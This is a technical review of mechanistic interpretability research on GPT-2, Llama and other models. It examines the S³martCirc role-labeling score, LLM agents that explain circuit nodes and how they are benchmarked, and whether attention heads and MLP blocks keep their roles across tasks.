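To check the role labels, Zheng and colleagues used the acronym circuit in GPT-2 small. S³martCirc found four of its eight heads:

| Head | Role found by hand | S³martCirc's label | Expected label |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | Previous token | Passthrough | Passthrough |
| 11.4 | Letter mover | Transforming | Transforming |
| 8.11 | Letter mover and bridge | Passthrough | Either |
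| 10.10 | Letter mover and bridge | Transforming | Either |

It missed previous token heads 2.2 and 4.11, bridge head 5.8 and letter mover 9.9. As with IOI, finding four of the eight could be impressive or close to chance. If all 60 nodes in the circuit were heads, a random choice would include 3.3 of the eight on average.

Heads 8.11 and 10.10 have both roles, so either label counts as a match. The method could therefore have been wrong on only two heads. It labeled both correctly, but random guessing would do the same one time in four. The paper doesn't report a similar check for IOI, where the known circuit has more heads.

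Zheng and colleagues deny that the different labels for heads 8.11 and 10.10 are a mistake. They argue that manual experiments isolate each thing a head can do, while S³martCirc measures the head's dominant contribution over many prompts. A head with several functions therefore gets the label for the function that most affects the circuit's behaviour.

The evidence on these two heads suggests that their labels should be swapped. García-Carrasco and colleagues ablated every head and then restored the circuit's heads one by one. Restoring 8.11 alone raised the logit difference for the third letter from about −1 to about 2, close to the full model's average across all three letters. They treat 8.11 as the main letter mover, and the third letter is the prediction target in S³martCirc. The bridge route, by contrast, has only a small effect. If the dominant function decides the label, 8.11 should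 be transforming. The passthrough label fits 10.10 better than 8.11, since 10.10's attention pattern shows more of the bridge behaviour.

FI compares a node's input with its output and has no term for the node's effect on the model's answer, so the reply is also wrong to treat it as a measure of that effect. FI weights all pairs of tokens equally, although a letter mover acts at the last position. An acronym prompt in this dataset has ten tokens, which make 45 pairs, and only nine of them include the last token. The other 80% reflect what the head does elsewhere in the prompt, where it may do nothing relevant.

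### Trying the score on simple nodes

A more direct test is to calculate FI for nodes whose behaviour we already know. The examples here are invented and don't come from the S³martCirc paper.

Start with a text of three tokens, "cup cup red", with vectors (1, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). A perfect previous token head attends one step back and copies what it finds without altering it. The first token can attend only to itself, so the three outputs are (1, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 0). In the input, tokens 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1 and the other two pairs have a similarity of 0. In the output, all three pairs have a similarity of 1. The score is

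$$\mathrm{FI} = \sqrt{\frac{(1-1)^2 + (0-1)^2 + (0-1)^2}{1^2 + 0^2 + 0^2}} = \sqrt{2} \approx 1.41$$

This is above 1, so a head that only copies gets the label "transforming". The same head, copying in exactly the same way, gets the opposite label on a different text. If it reads three different words, each with a similarity of 0.5 to the others, the first two outputs are copies of the same word, so their similarity rises to 1, while the other two pairs stay at 0.5. FI is then 0.58, so the head gets the label "passthrough".

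Suppose a head attends from each token to itself and reverses the sign of everything it reads, so (1, 0) becomes (−1, 0). Any later component that reads this output gets the opposite of the original information. But the similarities between the vectors don't change, so FI is 0 and the method classifies the head as passthrough. Because the loss divides by FI, the head is the most extreme passthrough node possible. Applying the same rotation to every vector also gives an FI of 0. A head that turned "Monday" into "Tuesday" and "Tuesday" into "Wednesday" would also score 0 if every pair of days were equally similar.

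Neurons raise a separate problem. The method treats a neuron's output as a single number for each token, and scaling that number to length one leaves only its sign. Two tokens' outputs then have a similarity of 1 if their signs match and −1 if they differ. For example, if three tokens have pairwise input similarities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, and the neuron's outputs are 3, 2.5 and 0.01, FI is 0.60 and the method labels the neuron passthrough. Changing the last output to −0.01 raises FI to 1.97 and changes the label to transforming, although the neuron's behaviour has hardly changed.

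| Invented node | Input similarities (pairs 1–2, 1–3, 2–3) | Output similarities | FI | Favoured label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Previous token copy, "cup cup red" | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 1, 1 | 1.41 | Transforming |
| Same head, three equally similar words | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 1, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.58 | Passthrough |
| Sign reversal | 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 0 | 0 | Passthrough |
| Neuron with outputs 3, 2.5, 0.01 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 1, 1, 1 | 0.60 | Passthrough |
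| Neuron with outputs 3, 2.5, −0.01 | 0.8, 0.6, 0.5 | 1, −1, −1 | 1.97 | Transforming |

Neurons make up more than 99% of the nodes in GPT-2 small, so for nearly every node FI depends only on the input similarities and a pattern of plus and minus signs. Averaging over many prompts would make the labels more stable, but it would not recover the information that the scaling removes.

The scaling affects heads too, because a head that writes almost nothing has the same output similarities as one that writes a strong signal in the same directions. If an attention sink head wrote the same tiny vector at every position, its output similarities would all be 1. If every pair of input tokens had a similarity of 0.4, its FI would be 1.5 and it would count as transforming. The discovery stage ought to remove such heads, but FI alone doesn't show that they write almost nothing.

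For attention heads, the score goes wrong mostly because it compares what a head writes at a position with what was already there. A head that moves information will usually fail this comparison because the information came from another position. It would make more sense to compare the head's output with the tokens it attended to, weighted by its attention. The previous token head then scores 0 on both texts, as a passthrough node should. The sign reversal would still score 0, however, so a working score would also need to compare the content of the input and output.

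### Do name movers belong among the transforming nodes?

Even a score that was correct in these cases could conflict with the labels Zheng and colleagues chose for known heads, especially name movers, which they labeled "transforming" although these heads copy.

The model selects one name at the name movers, but through their attention rather than through what they write. The copied name also needs little conversion to work as an output, because, as García-Carrasco and colleagues note, GPT-2 uses the same matrix to embed tokens and to turn the final vectors into logits. The case for calling letter movers transforming is slightly stronger, since they remove the space before the letter.

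One could defend the label by treating attention as part of the computation, since a name mover picks one name out of several, which is arguably the most important step in the task. But by that argument the label would also apply to S-inhibition heads, which pick out the repeated name and which Zheng and colleagues call passthrough. FI doesn't settle the matter because it compares inputs and outputs at the same position, so moving a name to the end of the sentence and moving a token one step forward count as the same kind of change.

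Negative name movers are also in the transforming group, and Wang and colleagues found that reversing the sign of their OV weights gives a copying score of 98%. Reversing a head's output doesn't change FI, so FI cannot distinguish a head that promotes the right answer from one that suppresses it.

Zheng and colleagues acknowledge that the roles are coarse by design and don't recover the detailed ones that people find by hand. They also acknowledge that the same node may get different labels in different tasks, because FI depends on a task's activations. Such a change would be hard to interpret, since the invented previous token head's label flipped when only the similarities between the words changed.

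## Can language model agents work out what each node does?

S³martCirc assigns roles with a fixed formula, so it cannot run another test when one looks wrong. A language model agent with access to a model's activations can check where a head attends, propose a role, test that role by patching or ablating the head, and revise it if the result doesn't fit.

In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents*, Haklay, Prakash and colleagues (2026) built an agent of this kind from Claude Opus 4.1. They gave it the nodes of six published circuits, in models from GPT-2 small to LLaMA-7B, along with 20 prompts for each task. The agent could view attention patterns, patch activations, write new prompts, and use the logit lens, which converts a node's output into scores for each word in the vocabulary. It made about 14 tool calls per node. GPT-5 then matched each of the agent's explanations to one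 of the published roles.

The agent often agreed with the published roles, but it had no consistent advantage over a one-shot system, in which the same model read a fixed set of results and answered once. *Automating interpretability with agents* reports a similar result for sparse autoencoder features, which are directions in a model's activations rather than nodes. An agent that could test its own explanations matched the scores of a fixed pipeline, and human experts scored lower than both. Either the extra experiments add little, or these scores don't measure what they add.

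### Why published roles make a poor answer key

No one knows the true roles of the nodes in a model trained on text. The published roles are researchers' conclusions, and some are doubtful. For example, earlier work had labelled head 2.6 in Pythia-160M a previous token head. When Haklay and colleagues ran the head on 150 ordinary texts, the previous token received the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent graded against the published label would lose marks for declining to call it a previous token head, even though that answer is reasonable.

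An agent can also get the right answer from memory. The team asked Claude Opus 4.1 what it knew about the IOI circuit without running any experiments. Claude put all 16 heads from five of the circuit's classes in the right class, and its only two mistakes were extra heads in the duplicate token class. GPT-5, which was grading the explanations, also recalled parts of the circuit. Claude's knowledge of the circuit would have been easy to miss, because it never mentioned recognising the task during the analysis and mostly didn't use the published names.

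Another problem is that an agent can guess the published mechanism when a task has few sensible solutions. One such task uses prompts like "The apple is in Box F, the computer is in Box Q... Box F contains the". Claude said that it didn't know the published circuit for this task, yet it often described a mechanism much like the published one.

To test whether the systems used the experimental evidence, the team mixed each IOI result with a randomly shuffled copy of itself. Accuracy barely changed until the shuffled copy made up more than 70% of the mixture, then fell substantially, so memory alone can't explain the scores. Memory may still have helped at lower noise levels, but the evidence may also have remained readable. If a head gives "Mary" a probability of 0.9, "Mary" still has about 0.27 at 70% noise. Shuffling moves about 0.63 to a random word, but an agent that compares several prompts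 could notice that the correct name is always near the top.

### Building models with known roles

One way to avoid these problems is to write the algorithm first and then build a model that carries it out. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) presents a compiler that does this for programs in RASP, a small language designed to describe transformer computations. The compiler turns an operation that works on each position separately into an MLP block. It turns an operation that selects positions and averages their values into an attention head, with the selection rule in the QK weights and the values to average in the OV weights.

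Their main example, a program called frac_prevs, computes the fraction of tokens so far that are "x":

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Token | c | x | a |
| Is it "x"? | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Output | 0 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

Tracr first turns the program into a graph of its variables and lists the values that each variable can take. It then translates every operation into an MLP block or a head, arranges these in layers so that each comes after the ones it depends on, and gives each variable its own dimensions in the residual stream. In the compiled model, one MLP block computes the second row of the table and one head in the next layer computes the third.

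Compiled models look very different from trained ones because most of their weights are zero and no two variables share a dimension. Lindner and colleagues tried to make them more realistic by training a projection that compressed the residual stream into fewer dimensions. A compressed sorting model still sorted almost perfectly, but the average cosine similarity between its layers' outputs and those of the original was only about 0.8. The compressed model stored each token's target position as a single number instead of using a separate dimension for each position, so the program no longer described the network exactly.

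In *InterpBench*, Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) instead trained new transformers to follow the programs. They assigned each variable in a program to a node and, during training, swapped in activations from other inputs. For example, if the input is "c x a" and the swapped values come from "x x a", the program's variable for whether each token is "x" becomes 1, 1, 0, and its output changes to 1, 1, 2/3. Replacing the assigned MLP block's output with its output on "x x a" should have the same effect on the network's output, and the training loss penalises any difference.

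Swaps of this kind don't stop other nodes from interfering, and the team found that other nodes often interfered. They therefore added a second penalty for any change to the answer, here 0, 1/2, 1/3, when training swaps the output of a node outside the circuit. The resulting collection has 86 models, 85 based on compiled programs and one on a simplified IOI circuit. Their weights are distributed much more like those of ordinary trained models.

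Nodes outside the circuit don't affect the output under mean ablation, but some do under zero ablation, which slightly weakens the guarantee. The training also doesn't constrain how each node computes its output, only how that output affects the answer.

### Five labels and a testing loop

Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, turned 84 of these models into a test for agents called AgenticInterpBench. They left out IOI because agents might remember it. The circuits contain 163 nodes in total, and the researchers gave each node a description and one of five labels based on the operation it implements in the program:

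| Label | Node type | Nodes | What the node does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mapper | MLP | 72 | Transforms the value at each position separately into a new value that is not just yes or no |
| Combiner | MLP | 33 | Merges two or more earlier signals into one |
| Indicator | MLP | 15 | Detects a property of one token and outputs yes or no |
| Aggregator | Attention head | 32 | Reduces several positions to a summary, such as a count or fraction |
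| Router | Attention head | 11 | Copies content from one position to another, chosen by position or index |

The HyVE agent receives the circuit and five examples of the model's inputs and outputs, and studies one node at a time. It writes and runs code to observe the node, proposes a role in plain language, then designs an intervention to test the proposal. If the result contradicts the proposal, it tries again, up to three times per node. It sees the five labels only after it has finished with every node, so they can't influence its hypotheses. It then assigns the labels and describes the task as a whole.

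On frac_prevs, HyVE with Claude Sonnet 4.6 compared the MLP block's outputs for different tokens. The output for "x" differed from the others by about 2.65, while the outputs for the other tokens differed from each other by at most 0.07. HyVE proposed that the block detects "x". It then replaced the block's output for an "x" with its output for another token, and then did the reverse. The normalised effects were about 0.97 and 0.99, where 1 would be a complete switch. HyVE correctly labelled the block an indicator.

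### How well the agents did

Khan and colleagues ran HyVE with four language models. Two of them, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, also graded all the descriptions as wrong (0), partly correct (0.5) or correct (1), and the lower of the two grades counted. Their grades agreed well with human raters' grades on a sample. The lower rows show the results without the testing stage, when HyVE kept its first hypothesis.

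| | GPT-5.4 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Qwen-3-Coder-30B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label accuracy | 0.74 | 0.79 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Description quality | 0.46 | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.25 |
| Task accuracy | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.83 | 0.25 |
| Code that ran without errors | 0.52 | 0.93 | 0.80 | 0.62 |
| Label accuracy, no testing | 0.70 | 0.73 | 0.69 | 0.68 |
| Description quality, no testing | 0.45 | 0.51 | 0.53 | 0.24 |
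| Task accuracy, no testing | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.24 |

The label accuracies are less impressive than they look, because an agent could get many labels right by guessing. Answering "mapper" every time would be right for 72 of the 163 nodes (44%). The agent also knows each node's type from the node's name, and only heads can be aggregators or routers, while only MLP blocks can have the other three labels. Without running any experiments, it could therefore call every MLP block a mapper and every head an aggregator, and be right for 104 nodes (64%). Qwen beat this by only about five nodes, and Claude by about 25.

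Descriptions are harder to guess than labels because they have to cover what the node does in the particular task. In frac_prevs, the attention head averages the is-it-"x" signal over all the tokens so far. One agent correctly described the head as computing a running fraction, but wrongly added that it attends more to "x" tokens. That would give the wrong fraction. For example, if the tokens in "c x a" got attention of 0.2, 0.6 and 0.2, the average would be 0.6 instead of 1/3. The label "aggregator" is right either way, but the description got only half marks. Taking the lower of two grades also reduces the description scores, but not by much. For GPT-5.4, the two graders' averages were 0.48 and 0.58, and the final score was 0.46.

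Task accuracy is even weaker evidence that an agent understood the nodes, since the agent can often infer the task from the five examples. HyVE's instructions tell it to trust the examples if they conflict with what it found inside the model. Khan and colleagues tried Claude Code, a general coding agent, on 31 of the circuits. It identified the task as often as HyVE did, even though it intervened on the model in only 15 cases and never loaded the model in four. HyVE did better on labels and descriptions.

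When a score is based only on final answers, an agent that guessed well can score as high as one that tested its explanation. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability* (Tan, 2025) describes a system that grades the research on whether the agent followed its plan, whether its experiments can be reproduced, and whether the findings generalise.

### Where the agents go wrong

Most failures came after the agent had proposed a reasonable role. On a sample of 17 nodes, a human rater judged that 94% of the hypotheses from GPT-5.4, Claude and Gemini followed fully from the agents' own observations. For Qwen the figure was 41%, because it often added details it had not observed.

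The tests were weaker than the hypotheses. Raters scored each plan from 0 to 2 for whether it would test the hypothesis. GPT-5.4 averaged 1.71, Gemini 1.41, Claude 1.24 and Qwen 0.71, although the raters agreed only modestly. One plan for the frac_prevs head was to replace its output with an average and check whether the running fraction changed. That would show that the head matters, but not whether it attends equally to all tokens or favours "x", so it could not have revealed the mistake about attention.

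Coding errors also kept agents from carrying out good plans. GPT-5.4 wrote the best plans, but only about half of its code ran without errors. Agents often confused the dimensions of arrays, misused the helper functions or mishandled the marker at the start of the text. These errors are probably easier to fix than poor experimental design, since better tools would prevent many of them.

### An addition circuit in Llama-3-8B

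To try HyVE on a model trained on text, Khan and colleagues used a published circuit that adds three numbers in Llama-3-8B. The circuit was published after the training cutoffs that the agents' developers report, so the agents were less likely to remember it. The published work did not give a role for every node, so the team worked out the roles of ten nodes from their own ablation and patching experiments on 99 prompts. The model got all 99 right when intact. Five of the nodes are heads that carry the numbers to the final token:

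| Head | Number it carries | Accuracy after removing it |
|---|---|---|
| 16.21 | First | 19% |
| 15.13 | Second | 37% |
| 15.3 | Third | 75% |
| 15.31 | Third (backup) | 98% alone, 41% if 15.3 is also missing |
| 16.1 | Third (second backup) | No drop alone, 12% if 15.3 and 15.31 are also missing |

Another node, the MLP block in layer 20, helps calculate the answer but doesn't write it directly. The team included the last four nodes as a trap. The logit lens suggests that they write the answer, but removing any one of them has almost no effect.

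Three human raters judged the agents' descriptions:

| Agent's model | Correct | Partly correct | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 8 | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-5.4 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 7 |

HyVE with Claude identified a backup head, even though such heads can make tests of one node at a time misleading. It first proposed that head 16.1 was a main route for the third number. Removing the head had no effect, so it proposed that the head was a backup and confirmed this by removing the other two heads as well. Gemini often treated a logit lens signal as proof that a node mattered.

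These results are encouraging, at least for Claude, but the agents were again graded against researchers' conclusions. The agents used much the same tools as the researchers, so both could miss the same things.

### Grading without an answer key

Haklay and colleagues propose a way to check an agent's work that needs no published roles. If two heads do the same job, then exchanging their weights should hardly change the model's output. For each pair of heads, they swap the QK weights and measure how far the next-token probabilities move, then do the same with the OV weights:

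$$\mathrm{dist}(h_1,h_2) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{QK}} + \sqrt{\mathrm{JSD}_{OV}}\right)$$

JSD is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the probabilities are unchanged. An agent that has grouped the heads by role should have put heads with small distances together. The silhouette score measures this for each head as

$$s = \frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where $a$ is the head's average distance to the rest of its group and $b$ is its average distance to the nearest other group. A score of 0.2 means that the head is 20% closer to its own group. The table gives the average over all heads, and the agent and one-shot columns are also averaged over repeated runs.

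| Circuit | Random groups | Published groups | Agent | One-shot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IOI, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| IOI, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms, GPT-2 small | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Object colours, GPT-2 medium | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Box contents, LLaMA-7B | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The agents' groups are better than random ones but usually worse than the published ones. Even the published groups have low scores, so either the roles are not sharply separated or weight swaps are a poor way to compare them.

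Swapping weights may be an unreliable way to test whether two heads share a role. If two heads barely affect the output, exchanging their weights will change little even if they do entirely different things, so the distance partly measures importance. Conversely, swapping two previous token heads that carry different information could do a lot of damage despite their shared role. The score also doesn't depend on how the agent describes each group, so an agent that grouped the name movers correctly but described them as detecting punctuation would lose no points.

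Haklay and colleagues call the method a proof of concept. To support it, they report that groupings with better silhouette scores tend to agree more with the published groups in four of the five circuits, with rank correlations of 0.32 to 0.74. In Pythia-160M the correlation was 0.03. This check relies on the published groups that the method is supposed to replace.

### What small compiled models can tell us

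Lindner and colleagues describe tests on compiled models as a minimum requirement. Gupta and colleagues similarly argue that a method that fails on InterpBench's tiny models, each with one algorithm, is unlikely to work on a large model. This argument is reasonable for an agent that runs ablations and patches, but less so for gradient-based methods, which can fail because of how the test models were made. Gupta and colleagues found unusually small gradients in their trained models, which may explain why ordinary attribution patching did badly on them.

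Success on AgenticInterpBench is harder to generalize to larger models, because its circuits have fewer than two nodes on average and the agent is told which nodes they are. Each model does only one task, and each node is designed to have one function. The ranking of the agents also changed on Llama-3-8B. Gemini had the best description and task scores on the benchmark's small models, but got seven of the ten Llama nodes wrong. Ten nodes in one circuit are too few to rank the agents reliably, but Gemini's errors show that a high benchmark score doesn't guarantee good explanations of a larger model.

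The five labels may not carry over either, and Khan and colleagues don't claim that the labels cover everything a transformer does. "Router" seems the closest label for a name mover, which copies content between positions, but a router chooses its source by position or index, while a name mover selects a name other than the repeated one. S-inhibition heads are even harder to place because they write a signal about where a repeated name is.

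Gupta and colleagues suggest building models that each contain many circuits. If some nodes in those models served several programs, the researchers would know every role in advance and could check whether an agent finds them all or stops at the first role that fits its prompts.

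## Do components keep their roles when the task changes?

A role label is useful across tasks only if the node keeps doing the same thing. Claims that a node is reused vary in strength, and the weakest is that two tasks use the same node. A stronger claim is that the node performs the same operation in both, such as copying whatever token it attends to. The strongest is that it also works on the same kind of content. Head 9.9 of GPT-2 small copies names in the IOI circuit and letters in the acronym circuit, so it performs the same operation on different content.

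### IOI and Colored Objects

*Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models* (Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick, 2023) compares IOI with a task called Colored Objects in GPT-2 Medium, which has about 355 million parameters and 24 layers of 16 attention heads. Each Colored Objects prompt gives a solved example, then describes three new objects, such as a blue pencil, a black necklace and a yellow lighter, and asks for the colour of one of them. On 1,000 prompts, the model always named one of the three colours but was right only 49.6% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing among the three.

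The team traced both circuits with path patching and found that they work in similar ways:

| Step | IOI | Colored Objects |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repetition | Duplicate token and induction heads detect the repeated name | Mostly the same heads detect the second mention of the object |
| Guide the mover heads | Inhibition heads 12.3, 13.4 and 13.13 steer them away from the repeated name | Content gatherer heads 11.6, 11.7 and 12.15 tell them which object the question is about |
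| Write the answer | Mover heads copy the other name, and negative mover head 19.1 lowers the logit of the repeated one | Mostly the same mover heads copy a colour |

To check the content gatherers' role, the researchers stopped them from attending to the question. Accuracy fell to 35%, about the level of guessing. Doing the same to three random heads from the same layers left accuracy at 49.9%.

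For each step, Merullo and colleagues kept the 2% of heads with the largest effects. The two circuits shared 25 of their 32 distinct heads, or 78%. Of the other seven, three inhibition heads and the negative mover appeared only in the IOI circuit, and three content gatherers appeared only in the Colored Objects circuit. Two random sets of the same sizes would share about two heads.

This shows that the tasks use many of the same nodes, but not that the nodes do the same things in both. A separate check of the mover heads showed that, in both tasks, the more these heads attend to a word, the more they raise its logit. They perform the same operation on names and colours, although their importance changes. Head 15.14 is the most important mover for Colored Objects, while 18.5 matters much more for IOI.

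### What the repair adds

The inhibition heads are active in both tasks, although the overlap count counts them as a difference between the two circuits. On Colored Objects, they attend to the colour words and to the answer of the solved example, without favouring the wrong colours. Patching them improved the logit difference by 1–3%. The negative mover put most of its attention on the first token and usually less than 5% on the relevant colours.

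Merullo and colleagues reasoned that if these heads could still function as they do in IOI, making them attend to the wrong colours should help the model. They forced each head to split its attention equally between the two wrong colours.

| Heads redirected | Accuracy on Colored Objects |
|---|---|
| None | 49.6% |
| Negative mover | 78.1% |
| Three inhibition heads | 81.5% |
| All four | 93.7% |

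The repair caused no new mistakes. The researchers had not modified the mover heads, but the repair changed their behaviour as the IOI circuit predicts. Their attention to wrong colours fell by an average of 8.7%, their attention to the right colour rose by 2.7%, and their direct contribution to the right answer roughly tripled.

Redirecting the four heads gives better evidence about roles than the 78% overlap does, because it tests a prediction about what the heads do. It also shows that the overlap can understate how much two tasks have in common. These heads are counted as part of the IOI circuit only, yet they can perform the same operation on colours.

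The accuracy figure is limited evidence because the researchers had to specify which two colours were wrong, which gives away the answer. The negative mover lowers the logit of whatever it attends to, so redirecting it to those colours would improve accuracy even if the rest of the circuit worked differently. The change in the movers' attention is better evidence, but the paper doesn't report a control that redirected other heads in the same layers, which would make it stronger.

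### How the overlap depends on what is counted

Merullo and colleagues chose the 2% cut-off because it was the strictest that still included the circuit heads for both tasks. They also compared the ten most important heads for each task in two larger models. The two lists shared five heads in GPT-2 Large and none in GPT-2 XL. Yet four of the ten heads most important for IOI in GPT-2 XL still acted as movers on Colored Objects, and one acted as a negative mover. A head can therefore keep its role in a new task without being among the most important heads there.

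The overlap also depends on whether MLP blocks are counted. Merullo and colleagues traced circuits for two less similar tasks in GPT-2 Medium. In Greater Than, the model completes a sentence like "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17" with a later year. In World Capitals, it names a country's capital. They report the overlap as a share of all components. The last column gives the overlap as a share of heads only, calculated from their lists.

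| Task | Circuit | Heads shared with Colored Objects | Share of all components | Share of heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greater Than | 9 heads, 9 MLP blocks | 4 | 22% | 44% |
| World Capitals | 7 heads, 9 MLP blocks | 4 | 25% | 57% |

The IOI and Colored Objects circuits contain only heads, so the last column is the fairer comparison. By that measure, 25 of the 29 IOI heads (86%) also appear in the Colored Objects circuit. These two similar tasks still share a larger fraction of their heads, but even a task with little obvious connection shares about half.

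It is less clear whether the shared heads perform the same operation in World Capitals. In IOI, a mover head attends to "Mary" and promotes "Mary", whereas in World Capitals it attends to "France" and promotes "Paris". Merullo and colleagues suggest that early MLP blocks have already added information about the capital at the position of "France", so the head only moves it. Patching showed that these heads depend mainly on early MLP blocks at that position, but it didn't show that the blocks supply the capital. Elhelo and Geva found heads in other models whose own weights map countries to their capitals.

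### Do unrelated tasks share a circuit too?

Two tasks might share a node because they use the same algorithm, or because the model needs that node for almost everything. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities using five Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 models with 2.6 to 4 billion parameters. Their six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about the colour of an object, and the easy and hard versions of a science exam.

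For each task, they scored every node on 1,000 examples and kept the top 10% for each example. The task's circuit consisted of the nodes that made the cut in at least half of the examples. They then measured two properties. Consistency is the average share of an example's nodes that belong to the task's circuit:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

where $S$ is the task's circuit and $C_i$ is the set of nodes kept for example $i$. Specificity compares the damage from removing the task's own circuit with the average damage from removing the other five:

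$$\text{gap}_A = \Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \neq A}\Delta_A^B$$

where $\Delta_A^B$ is the fall in accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$. If removing the addition circuit lowers addition accuracy by 60 points and removing the others lowers it by 58 on average, the gap is 2 points.

The researchers ran the whole analysis with two attribution methods: attribution patching with integrated gradients, and relevance patching, which changes how the gradient passes back through the network. They also repeated the analysis with individual MLP neurons as the nodes. The table gives the median reuse and the mean gap.

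| | Heads and MLP blocks | MLP neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Reuse, integrated gradients | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Reuse, relevance patching | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, integrated gradients | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, relevance patching | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

Different examples of a task use mostly the same heads and MLP blocks, but removing another task's circuit does almost as much damage as removing the task's own. With integrated gradients, the circuits for two different tasks overlapped by 0.56 on average, where 1 means identical. The circuits that the two methods found for the same task overlapped by only 0.23. An overlap between tasks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how much of it comes from the method.

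In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six circuits. They were 14 of the model's 28 MLP blocks and only 3 of its 672 heads. Li and Subramani looked at where the three heads attended from the last position, using 16 prompts per task:

- Head 4.10 puts 76% of its attention on the start of the text, so it is an attention sink.
- Head 9.21 divides most of its attention between the start of the text and the body of the prompt. On multiple-choice questions, it attends to the answer labels more than about 90% of heads do.
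- Head 15.18 puts 74% of its attention on the body of the prompt. This includes 34% on the digits in addition, 47% on the truth values in Boolean logic and 47% on the names in IOI.

Head 15.18 might perform the same operation on the relevant part of any prompt, with different content each time. But the researchers measured only its attention, so we don't know whether it writes the same kind of information in each task.

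Li and Subramani criticise earlier work, including Merullo and colleagues', for treating shared components as evidence of a shared algorithm. The objection is fair for the 78% overlap but not for the repair, which tested what the heads do.

The lack of specificity is also stronger evidence about MLP blocks than about heads. With integrated gradients, the addition circuit in Llama-3.2-3B contains all 28 MLP blocks, and the other five circuits each contain more than half of them. In Gemma 2 2B, the addition circuit contains 24 of the 26 blocks. Removing that much of a model could ruin its performance on any task, so the gap could be close to zero even if the heads had very specific roles. Li and Subramani don't report the same test for heads alone.

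When the team used a stricter cut-off, keeping only the top 1% of nodes, only the addition circuit became task-specific in most models. They also removed just the components that one task's circuit had and another's lacked. Removing addition's exclusive components eliminated 95% of the model's accuracy on addition but only 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the exclusive components hurt other tasks about as much as the task itself.

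Neurons showed the opposite pattern. Removing a task's neuron circuit mostly harmed that task, except in IOI, where accuracy did not change. Only the two versions of the science exam had circuits that overlapped substantially. However, few neurons recurred from one example to the next, so even the weakest claim, that the same node is used, often fails within a single task. Sparse autoencoder features in Gemma 2 2B behaved much like neurons, so using them instead of neurons did not make circuits both consistent and specific.

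### Heads that keep turning up in separate searches

Another approach is to search for heads on one narrow task at a time and see whether the same ones keep appearing. *From Relation-Specific Heads to Shared Interventions* (Zheng and Shi, 2026) does this for contextual entrainment, a model's tendency to repeat words from earlier in the prompt even when they are irrelevant. For example, after "The capital of Japan is Tokyo. The capital of China is", the model gives "Tokyo" a higher probability than it would without the first sentence. Earlier work had found heads whose removal reduces this effect and described them as largely specific to each relation.

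Zheng and Shi tested 19 relations, including capitals, materials, body parts and kinds of animal, and grouped them into four families. In Llama-3.1-8B, they trained a mask to find the heads whose removal most favoured the right answer over the distracting one, and selected the top 80 of 1,024. They ran this search once for each relation, once for each family and once on a mixture of all the relations.

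Their main measure is how much of the harm from the distracting sentence the ablation undoes:

$$R = \frac{M_{\text{ablated}} - M_{\text{distracted}}}{M_{\text{clean}} - M_{\text{distracted}}}$$

where $M$ is the logit of the right answer minus that of the distracting one. Suppose this margin is 5 without the distracting sentence and 2 with it. An ablation that raises it back to 5 has a recovery of 1, while one that raises it to 5.9 has a recovery of 1.3.

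| 80 heads ablated | Average recovery |
|---|---|
| Found by the search on all relations | 1.46 |
| Found by the search on the tested relation | 1.40 |
| Found most often by the single-relation searches | 1.35 |
| Found rarely by the single-relation searches | 0.08 |

On average, a single-relation search found 33 of the 80 heads from the mixed search, compared with about 6 expected by chance. This is more convincing evidence of a shared component than the combined overlap. Of the 80 heads, 75 appeared in at least one single-relation search, but 19 random sets of 80 heads would be expected to include about 63 of them. The heads that appeared most often were also nearly as effective as those from the mixed search.

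Ablating heads found on the tested relation improved the margin most, by 4.72 logits, compared with 3.16 for heads found on another relation in the same family and 2.80 for heads found on a relation in a different family. Zheng and Shi conclude that each search finds a mixture of general heads and heads suited to the relation or its family.

They also argue that the effect of a family's heads depends largely on the general ones. When they excluded the general heads and took the next 80 in the family's ranking, average recovery fell from 1.31 to 0.96. But this is weak evidence, because replacing the highest-ranked heads in any list with lower-ranked ones should reduce its effect.

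A recovery above 1 means that zeroing the heads helps the right answer more than the distracting sentence hurt it. A gentler test replaced the heads' outputs at the last position with their values from the prompt without the distracting sentence. This recovered 60% of the lost margin for the heads from the mixed search, compared with 6.5% for the rarely found heads.

The single-relation searches also seem to select heads that help with ordinary recall. On prompts with no distracting sentence, the intact model had the right answer among its top three 82.9% of the time. Ablating the mixed-search heads raised this to 84.1%, while ablating the heads from a single-relation search lowered it to 78.5% on average. If you searched only for "country to capital" heads, you could easily mistake a general copying head for one specific to capitals, or the reverse.

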